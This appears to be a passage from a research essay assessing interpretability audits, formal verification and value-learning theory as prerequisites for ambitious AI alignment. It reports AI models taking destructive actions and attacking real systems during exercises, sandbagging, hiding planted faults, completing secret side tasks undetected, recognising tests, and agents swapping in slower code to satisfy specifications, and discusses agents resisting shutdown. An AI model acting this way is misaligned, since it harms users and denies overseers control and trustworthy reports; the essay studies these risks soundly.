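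These results may understate what auditors can do now. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, far behind the best ones of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use the same tools more effectively. But earlier work suggests that narrow extra training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces inside a network, so a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

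### Leading models and the 2027 target

Auditors of the leading models have no known correct answers to check their findings against. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. This is useful because a model that doesn't recognise a boundary needs different training from one that recognises it and crosses it anyway.

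Anthropic had applied similar methods to Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that model's system card, researchers found directions in the activations that corresponded to emotions. Strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions more common and strengthening negative ones made them less common, so a developer could not safely assume that a cheerful model would be careful. The researchers also trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. This version sometimes makes things up, so they treat a concept as well supported only if it keeps appearing at different points in a text. That precaution is sensible, but the model could make the same mistake at every point.

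In September 2026 Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. Interpretability is meant to answer questions like what a model really believes. Anthropic's researchers also investigated this without looking inside the model, by editing the record of the exercise to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked, so a mistaken belief was probably not the whole explanation.

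The same month, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, because the incidents had made the company less certain. The new model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. If developers can't rely as much on what a model writes, they will need to depend more on interpretability.

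Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped the company's notice. It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained its current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that knew when it was being tested could weaken several of them at once. The report lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the next model, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but calls such judgements "a function of vibes".

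In April 2025 Amodei announced that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this would be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's essay but attributes the five-to-ten-year forecast to what "AI companies project", when it is the bet of one well-informed person who runs an AI company.

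With 2027 less than a month away, published results are well short of the goal. The best tool in *AuditBench*, which was not an interpretability tool, missed 42% of planted faults. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has another twelve months.

### More modest aims

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Google DeepMind comparison, used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He argues against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't expect high reliability from examining a model's behaviour either, so he wants developers to combine many imperfect checks. For example, they could set up situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, and use interpretability to learn more. Smith and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have become less ambitious too. They doubt that a network contains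 a single true set of concepts, and would be satisfied with an approximation good enough to show, for instance, whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

If Nanda is right, people who postpone value learning until interpretability is reliable may wait forever. They could instead apply the acceptance test to the whole collection of checks, including whatever interpretability can contribute. But the collection would have to be very good, because many of the checks work only if the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

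Others still think that looking inside models is essential, including Goodfire, which sells interpretability. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* begins with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users extravagantly and encouraged impulsive behaviour. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and users found it. This is weak evidence that interpretability was needed, because flattery was one of the behaviours that the agent in *AuditBench* reliably found just by talking to the models. Better test conversations might have been enough to catch it.

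The case for interpretability is stronger for faults a model hides on purpose. Amodei compares judging a possibly deceptive model by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could use only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The failures of sparse autoencoders are also failures of only one method, and Smith and colleagues themselves say it is extremely hard to tell which of its flaws are fundamental and which will be fixed.

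### Against the acceptance test

In the acceptance test for interpretability, one team secretly trains some systems to please inspectors and to hide that they are doing so. A second team must then identify those systems from their internals alone. *AuditBench* keeps the planted faults secret from its auditing agent, uses models trained to hide them, and includes a reasonable number of models. But the agent could talk to the models throughout, so its scores don't show what it could have found from the internals alone. All 56 models also had a planted fault, so the experiment measures misses but not false alarms. The lack of a false-alarm rate is a serious gap if bad systems are rare, and the rate could be high, as suggested by the models that confessed to imaginary faults under honesty steering.

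*AuditBench* is harder than the test in one respect, because its agent had to work out what the fault was, while the second team would know what it was looking for. That team could plant the same aim in its own models and train a probe on them. The team might then pass the test, given how well probes did on harmful requests.

The pass might mean little if the probe had only learned to detect some accidental mark of how the first team made the systems with the planted aim, as the harmless requests shared their question marks. A system that had learned to manipulate people in ordinary training wouldn't carry that mark. *AuditBench* shows how much the training method matters. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The first team should therefore plant the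 aim in several ways and keep at least one of them secret from the second team. The limits on misses and false alarms should apply to the systems made in the secret way.

None of these audits tests whether researchers can find where a network represents what people want, which value learning also requires. Researchers could test this by teaching a model an imaginary person's preferences, asking a second team to read them from the activations, and then changing what the team found to see whether the model's choices change to match. They could check the team's reading because they invented the preferences, but they would need better theory to know the right answer for real people.

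## Judging what formal verification can guarantee

Auditors who examine a network's internals and testers who examine its behaviour see only the cases they try. Formal verification can cover every case, but it proves only that the system, as engineers have described it, meets the requirement they have written. If the description or the requirement is wrong, the system can still cause harm even when the proof is correct.

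### A proof about a drug pump

A machine-checked proof shows that a model satisfies a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and the specification is a precise statement of what must always be true. The proof proceeds in small steps, each of which follows a fixed rule of logic.

Suppose a hospital has a pump that releases a painkiller on request. The specification is that no patient receives more than 4 g in any 24 hours. Let *D* be the amount, in grams, that the patient has received in the past 24 hours. When the patient requests a dose *d*, the pump's program releases it only if *D* + *d* ≤ 4.

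At the start, *D* is 0. While the pump is idle, *D* can only fall, because old doses drop out of the 24-hour window. When the pump releases a dose, *D* rises to *D* + *d*, which the program has just checked is at most 4. Nothing else can happen in the model, so the proof shows that *D* never exceeds 4 there, no matter what the patient requests or for how long.

Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant like Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel checks only the proof, so the proof's author can be careless or even dishonest. This appeals to people who want to use AI systems they don't trust, but they still have to make sure that nobody has changed the statement being proved. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of redefining "greatest member of a set" to mean just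 "member". A theorem about the greatest member then looks the same but is much easier to prove.

Now suppose a patient's damaged liver cannot cope with 4 g a day. The pump gives him 4 g, which poisons him. The proof is still valid, but the specification was wrong, because the hospital wanted a safe dose and wrote down a number that is safe for most people. The model can be wrong too. If another patient took the same painkiller at home that morning, the model's assumption that *D* starts at 0 is false.

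The hospital could replace the 4 with a limit *L* that a doctor sets for each patient on arrival. The proof still works. The hard part is now choosing *L*, which takes knowledge of livers and other medicines, and a judgement about how much risk is worth taking to relieve pain. The specification also permits a pump that never releases any painkiller.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to apply this method to powerful AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a guarantee connecting the two. The guarantee can be a probability. If *W* is a set of world models, any of which might be right, it can take this form:

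for every *w* in *W*, the probability under *w* that the system violates the specification is at most *ε*.

In one version, a "gatekeeper" stands between the AI system and the world. The system must submit a proof with each plan, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand how the system came up with the plan, which is a great advantage if interpretability stays as unreliable as it is now.

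Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the serious threats from AI are in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's lander, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal just moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

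Nora Ammann, who now directs the British government's main programme on this approach, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is true. For example, a model can support a proof by giving only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting its exact value. Engineers can also monitor the real system and switch to a simpler backup when its behaviour departs from the model. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on the same programme, adds that the approach offers a measurable level of risk and doesn't require a failure rate of 0%.

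The reply about exactness is right but incomplete, because a cautious rule can also block useful things. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would check only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and block the virus if so. She acknowledges that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Experiments would still be needed to establish that the rule catches every dangerous virus, because this can only be an assumption in a proof.

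A cautious model of people is even harder to find. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce one for human psychology. Another suggested building on her idea that the AI system should also prove its solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. If people can safely receive *N* bits from a manipulative system, they use it at most *N* times. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*, and that the system could pass extra information through how long it takes to answer. Even if these problems were solved, a value learner could hardly work this way, because it has to learn from people and discuss difficult cases with them.

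Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and says that it isn't meant to solve ambitious alignment. The approach usually involves specifying which situations a system must avoid in a particular setting, which is much easier than specifying everything people prefer. Anyone who postpones ambitious value learning until formal verification can guarantee it is therefore waiting for something that one of the method's main advocates doesn't promise. She does offer a way to contain a powerful system while people use it for engineering, which would be more useful in MIRI's first step than in its second.

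### ARIA's changes of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could run things like energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

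ARIA has dropped much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million grant to develop the machine learning the scheme needed, and moved the money to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund would arrive without it. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of work on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application.

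In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

The programme's results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and modelled their work mathematically. ARIA has chosen eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones, and is still building and testing its main toolkit. It has not yet shown a powerful AI system running something important in the physical world under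 a mathematical guarantee.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. The changes have also moved the programme towards problems whose specifications are relatively easy to write, since it is much easier to specify what a firewall should block than what makes a good clinical trial. Ammann writes in the revised plan that as proof gets easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. One branch of the programme therefore studies how to find out what people want and how to combine their preferences. It will succeed if the specifications come close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is much the same problem as value learning, except that the answer goes into a specification instead of a trained network.

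### The falling price of proof

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. The classic example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code and that proving it correct had taken about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods, or about two lines of code per person per working day. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. According to Ammann, seL4 and other verified components withstood long attacks by hired teams on the real systems that used them, including a crewed helicopter.

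Until recently, automation helped only a little. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists earlier systems that proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. One of the stronger systems proved 40.4% of 10,842 theorems.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten leading models on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but could prove existing code correct for only 13.8%. It produced a correct specification, code and proof together for 6.8%.

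By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proved all of them (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The benchmark and a few extra problems gave 1,325 theorems, which agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 proved in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried each theorem first, also proved them all, for about $640 in total instead of about $1,800.

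The rise from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress made in five months. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each problem, while the agents had up to 40 official checks and could run Lean as often as they liked between checks. Serbanuta and colleagues also tried the original task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen some of the answers in training, because those reference proofs have been public since May, though the Lean proofs were new.

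Agents also do well on software larger than short competition problems. Lwin gave agents 100 proof tasks from real projects, including compilers and cryptographic circuits. Without specialised tools, Claude Code and Codex proved between 93 and 100 of them, for $68 to $157 per run. Under a stricter rule about which assumptions a proof may use, the scores fell to between 82 and 89, partly because some projects already contained unproved lemmas. In another test, GPT-6 Astra produced a verified development of about 28,600 lines, although a person helped with strategy.

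Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects, and ten of the other 16 were not finished by any agent. Most of the unmet specifications needed a chain of supporting lemmas that the agent never found. These scores probably understate what is possible now, because December's leading models are newer and some of the weaker agents were still writing when time ran out.

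Verifying a kernel like seL4 would still be a large project, but waiting has clearly made proof easier, and the effort it takes is no longer a strong reason for a developer to postpone anything. Proof search also requires almost no knowledge of people, so developers could give it to a system that doesn't model humans. But in all of these experiments except the full VeriContest task, people had written or approved the specifications beforehand.

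### Specifications that miss the point

AI systems that write their own specifications can produce proofs that guarantee very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) recreated an earlier method of generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what their output should be. For those programs, the verifier checked things like whether the program would eventually stop, but not whether its answer was right.

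Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The most natural explanation is a faulty specification, but the failures don't prove this, since a test or a translation tool can also be wrong.

Experts make these mistakes too. After people had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, Xie and colleagues tested them on deliberately wrong answers and found that 60 of them would have accepted at least one. One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a list. Its specification would have allowed a program to answer −9 and −8, which aren't positions in the list.

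A specification can also leave out something that everyone takes for granted. In five of the Vero runs, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify. The new programs met every specification because none of them covered speed.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why this problem is harder than proof. Someone who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list may want 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 2, 3, 4, or she may want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A kernel can check a proof of either version, but only she knows which one she meant. One solution is to ask her. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which the possible programs give different outputs and shows the user an example. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

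Specifications of this kind should become easier to produce as AI improves. GPT-5.5 already wrote correct ones for 57% of the VeriContest problems, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there. Developers can measure that progress because the problems have known answers and users recognise the right one as soon as they see it.

Proofs that are easy to produce will also help with some errors. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that several contradicted one another, which exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The hospital could similarly use a prover to check whether its specification permits a pump that never releases anything. But as Ye and colleagues point out, such checks cannot establish that a specification means the right thing. A prover could have found the problem with the liver only if someone had already included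 the liver in the model.

People mostly learn what a specification of harm should include by seeing what goes wrong. Hospitals find out which patients react badly to a drug, and the next specification includes them. Waiting improves specifications in this way, but the improvement comes from doctors and accident investigators, and is no faster when proofs cost a dollar each. People can also learn this way only from technologies already in use. A ban on advanced AI would prevent most of the accidents that show which rules are missing, and it would be reckless to allow the accidents in order to learn from them.

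Human values are harder still, because often nobody can recognise the right answer. TiCoder works because a programmer can look at a short list and say whether it is what she wanted. She cannot do the same for a proposal to reshape society with a technology that doesn't exist yet. AI systems can draft a thousand specifications of human welfare and show her surprising consequences of each. This would probably improve her thinking, but it wouldn't tell her when she had reached the right specification. This wait is therefore mostly for theory.

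The first half of the acceptance test for formal verification requires a checker to accept a proof about the system that will actually run. This can be done for ordinary software. But a value learner would probably be a neural network with billions of parameters or more, which Hatfield-Dodds considers completely intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, and says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't involve proving things about large networks. The proof would instead be about a gatekeeper, which would need its own specification of what people want.

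In the second half, reviewers must find most of the errors that colleagues have planted in the specification. None of these studies tested reviewers this way. Serbanuta and colleagues had agents review many of the specifications they had translated for their prover, and the agents found none that were wrong or weakened. But without planted errors, we can't know how many the agents would have caught. Xie and colleagues' experts missed at least 60 in 1,006, on short problems with clear answers.

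Developers could run this half of the test now, on drug pumps and power grids, where specialists agree fairly well about what counts as harm. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the errors there than they would in a specification of human values.

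## Judging progress in the theory of values and agency

A proof checker can check an AI system against a specification of human values only after somebody has written one. Writing one requires a theory that defines a person's values, including in cases where she makes mistakes, changes her mind or has never considered the question. The best-known attempt is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. This description is too informal for a programmer to calculate anything from it.

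An AI system can't use a definition of values if no evidence could reveal the values being defined, so the theory also has to specify when a system can learn someone's values. It must also describe an agent that learns them while staying corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off even when it is sure they are wrong. Knowing what people want doesn't make an agent corrigible, because an agent that thinks it knows exactly what its user wants has a reason to stop her from switching it off when it believes she is making a mistake.

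### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Ann could have tea in the morning, but she always picks coffee. Here are three explanations, with numbers for how much she values each drink.

| Ann is | Coffee | Tea | How she chooses | She picks | A helpful system brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a competent coffee lover | 1 | 0 | the higher number | coffee | coffee |
| a perfectly mistaken tea lover | −1 | 0 | the lower number | coffee | tea |
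| indifferent, with a habit | 0 | 0 | coffee, whatever the numbers | coffee | either |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a planner *p* turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

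*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose an AI system watches Ann until it can predict what she would do in any situation. It has nothing more to learn from watching her, and all three explanations still fit. So does every other set of values, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π. Asking Ann what she likes doesn't help either, because answering is another action, and someone who gets everything backwards would describe her wishes backwards too.

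This ignorance can lead to large losses. If Ann is the mistaken tea lover, a system that brings her coffee loses a full point. A system that tosses a coin loses half a point on average, whether she loves coffee or tea. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. They show that, whatever a system does, some set of values consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

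When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ann's behaviour is a million bits long. Any correct account of her values and her planner also reproduces her behaviour when run, so it can't be much shorter than that. But the habit explanation needs only the million bits plus a short instruction, perhaps 100 bits, that attributes the behaviour to a person who wants nothing.

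The true account must also specify which of Ann's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. If this takes 10,000 extra bits, and each bit halves an explanation's probability, as in the usual formula, the habit explanation starts out 2^9,900 times as probable.

Simplicity also can't rule out the exact opposite of the truth. Multiplying all the values by −1 and having the planner treat low numbers as high ones turns a true account into its opposite. These two small changes leave the behaviour the same. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complicated would exclude all three rows of the table but allow mixtures of them.

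Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They can only conjecture that the true account is longer, since nobody has a true account to measure. Their evidence is that human error is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of people's values would have to include facts like that for every bias.

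Nobody would believe that Ann is a perfectly mistaken tea lover. People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what a person is likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. People can't have learned these from observing behaviour alone. This is a version of David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

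### What restores an answer

The result leaves value learning possible for anyone willing to assume something. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random slips. In the usual formula, the odds that Ann picks coffee over tea are

e^(*β*(*c* − *t*)),

where *c* and *t* are the values of coffee and tea, and *β* says how reliably she picks what she prefers. If she picks coffee on 73 mornings out of 100, *β*(*c* − *t*) is about 1. If she picks juice over tea on 88 mornings out of 100, the corresponding number is about 2, so her preference for juice over tea is twice as strong as her preference for coffee over tea. The data can't separate strong preferences carelessly followed from weak ones carefully followed, but for choosing her breakfast this hardly matters.

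The formula gives this answer only if *β* is positive. A negative *β* describes someone who tends to pick what she likes less, and if all her preferences are reversed, it fits the same breakfast choices equally well. The positive sign is therefore an assumption that more data on her breakfasts can't support.

Random slips are also a poor model of human error. If a woman pays for a gym membership but never goes, a system that allows only for random slips will infer with more confidence each week that she doesn't want to exercise. Owain Evans and colleagues had programs infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. If a program allows for this bias and she signs a contract that fines her for skipping the gym, it can infer that she is probably fighting temptation. But this inference assumes that what she decides in advance reflects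 her values better than what she does when it is time to go.

Once the observer has assumed a planner, more varied evidence removes some of the ambiguity. A man who takes the bus to the library every Saturday may like buses or libraries, and an observer can find out which by seeing what he does on a Saturday when the library is closed. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a more general result for agents that choose with random slips of the kind above. Many reward functions fit such an agent's behaviour in one environment, but its behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. Joar Skalse and colleagues later worked out which ambiguities remain with different kinds of data, such as demonstrations and comparisons, and which of them matter for a given use. The acceptance test for theory also checks whether an ambiguity matters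 for the intended use.

Looking inside the person could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. Her action fits both aims, even though they are opposites here, but someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's manner. Interpretability might supply such evidence for an AI system, and brain science for a person. Whoever examined Alice's brain would still need to work out which signals represent the cards, because the signals are not labelled.

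Another suggestion is to let an AI system learn the normative assumptions from the judgements people make about one another. Large language models have already been trained on many of these. But a system that predicts them perfectly has learned only what people call a mistake, and to infer what is a mistake, it must assume that the judgements are right. People's judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's assessments of their own values shifted with the order of the questions.

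The acceptance test for theory has experimenters check the theorists' assumptions about human error, but experiments can check only some of them. Experimenters can measure how much a few irrelevant digits raise the price somebody will pay for chocolate, but not whether paying the higher price is a mistake, because the behaviour would be the same either way. The test should therefore separate assumptions about what people do, which experiments can check, from assumptions about what counts as an error, which people have to accept or reject. More research will help with the first kind, but the second also requires agreement, which may never come.

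### Learning values and staying corrigible

The framework of planners and rewards also shows why learning someone's values correctly might not make an agent safe. Suppose Ann makes mistakes in running her own life and achieves 60 out of a possible 100 by her own standards. An agent that knows her values and wants to maximise them can raise that score by taking her decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the darker side of the argument that a robot shouldn't always obey an irrational person.

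Their attempted definition is that an agent has overridden a person, Ann, if it has put her in a situation where her own behaviour serves her values badly. This correctly covers manipulative advertising, but it has no natural baseline, so an agent that merely fails to make Ann perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They concede that the definition doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. An overseer would need those ideas to tell help from manipulation, which Garrabrant despaired of doing by inspecting a network.

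More recent work gets further by avoiding the problem. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi puts an agent's objectives in strict order, so that no success at its task can compensate for disobeying people or blocking access to its off-switch. He proves a limit on how often such an agent will break these rules, even if it has learned them slightly wrong. He also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent that attackers have altered will ever stop being corrigible. The ordering protects Ann's control over the agent without defining her values, so it is more useful to people who want to postpone value learning than to people waiting for the theory that would end the postponement.

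### The record of agent foundations

MIRI worked on this theory for longer than almost anyone. In its agent foundations programme, it tried to replace the textbook picture of an agent, which stands outside the world and chooses how to act on it, with one that fits a machine made of the same material as the rest of the world. In 2017, MIRI divided the work into four areas. Value learning was part of only one, robust delegation, which is the problem of how to safely hand a task to another agent.

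MIRI also graded its own progress in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), which scores each topic from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) based on the year's largest technical result.

| Topic | Question | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How should an agent judge mathematical claims it can't yet compute, and a world that contains it? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
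| Decision theory | What does choosing mean for an agent that is part of the world? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | How can an agent stay correctable when its design is wrong? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | How can designers give a system the right goals? | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Value specification and error tolerance, the two topics closest to learning values and staying corrigible, had the lowest scores. Both did worse than MIRI had forecast, which was a 3 for error tolerance in both years and a 3 for value specification in 2016. The high scores went to the most mathematical topic, where researchers can tell when they have proved something.

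The scores don't show that the theory is impossible, since they also reflect how many hours people put in. MIRI planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in total in 2017, which is tiny for a research field. Much of the work on reasoning and decisions was meant to reduce confusion about how any intelligent system thinks, and nobody at MIRI expected it to define human values.

MIRI's later verdict was mostly about time. Its leaders thought the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived, and they stopped putting their own effort into it. The push that "largely failed" was a separate, newer one. For someone considering postponement, slow progress is much less discouraging than no progress, since postponement is meant to provide more time. But a field that scored 1 and 2 on the most important question would need either a great deal of time or much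 faster researchers.

Other groups have since proved results that apply more clearly to real systems. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. The theorem concerns agents whose goals the observer sets. Value learning is harder because the learner observes people whose goals it doesn't know and whose beliefs may be wrong.

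### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems answered several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, so the theory of values and agency may be able to advance faster than a small nonprofit could develop it.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. There is no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several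 independently written programs had checked the proof.

Alpöge steered much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he began in an easier mathematical setting, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude supplied a key suggestion towards the end. The work took months. Torres, citing a report in *Quanta Magazine*, notes that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

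One of OpenAI's results is about multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The school method takes about *n*³ steps, so its exponent is 3. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians re-proved this result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) explains it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

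That second proof works by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size that a separate theorem says they must have. So for tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, every method needs at least about 2.8 million multiplications and divisions.

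Claude also refuted two assumptions that theorists had built a large part of their subject on. The first was that checking whether three numbers in a list of *n* sum to zero can't be done in much less than *n*² steps. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, before allowing for overhead, but under the assumptions no such improvement was possible at any size. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Claude's algorithm adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982.

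Armstrong and Mindermann think that no simple procedure leads from behaviour to values, partly because people have looked for one for thousands of years. They call this indicative rather than a proof, and these results make it weaker evidence. Specialists had spent decades looking for a faster way to add up three numbers, and an idea from 1982 turned out to be enough, even though many had come to treat a closely related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field.

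The refutations spread quickly because theorists had already proved that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for many others. They had meant these proofs as evidence that all the problems were hard, but when one problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs gave new algorithms for others. Theorists of value could prepare in the same way by proving which definitions of value would follow from which assumptions before anyone knows which assumptions to make.

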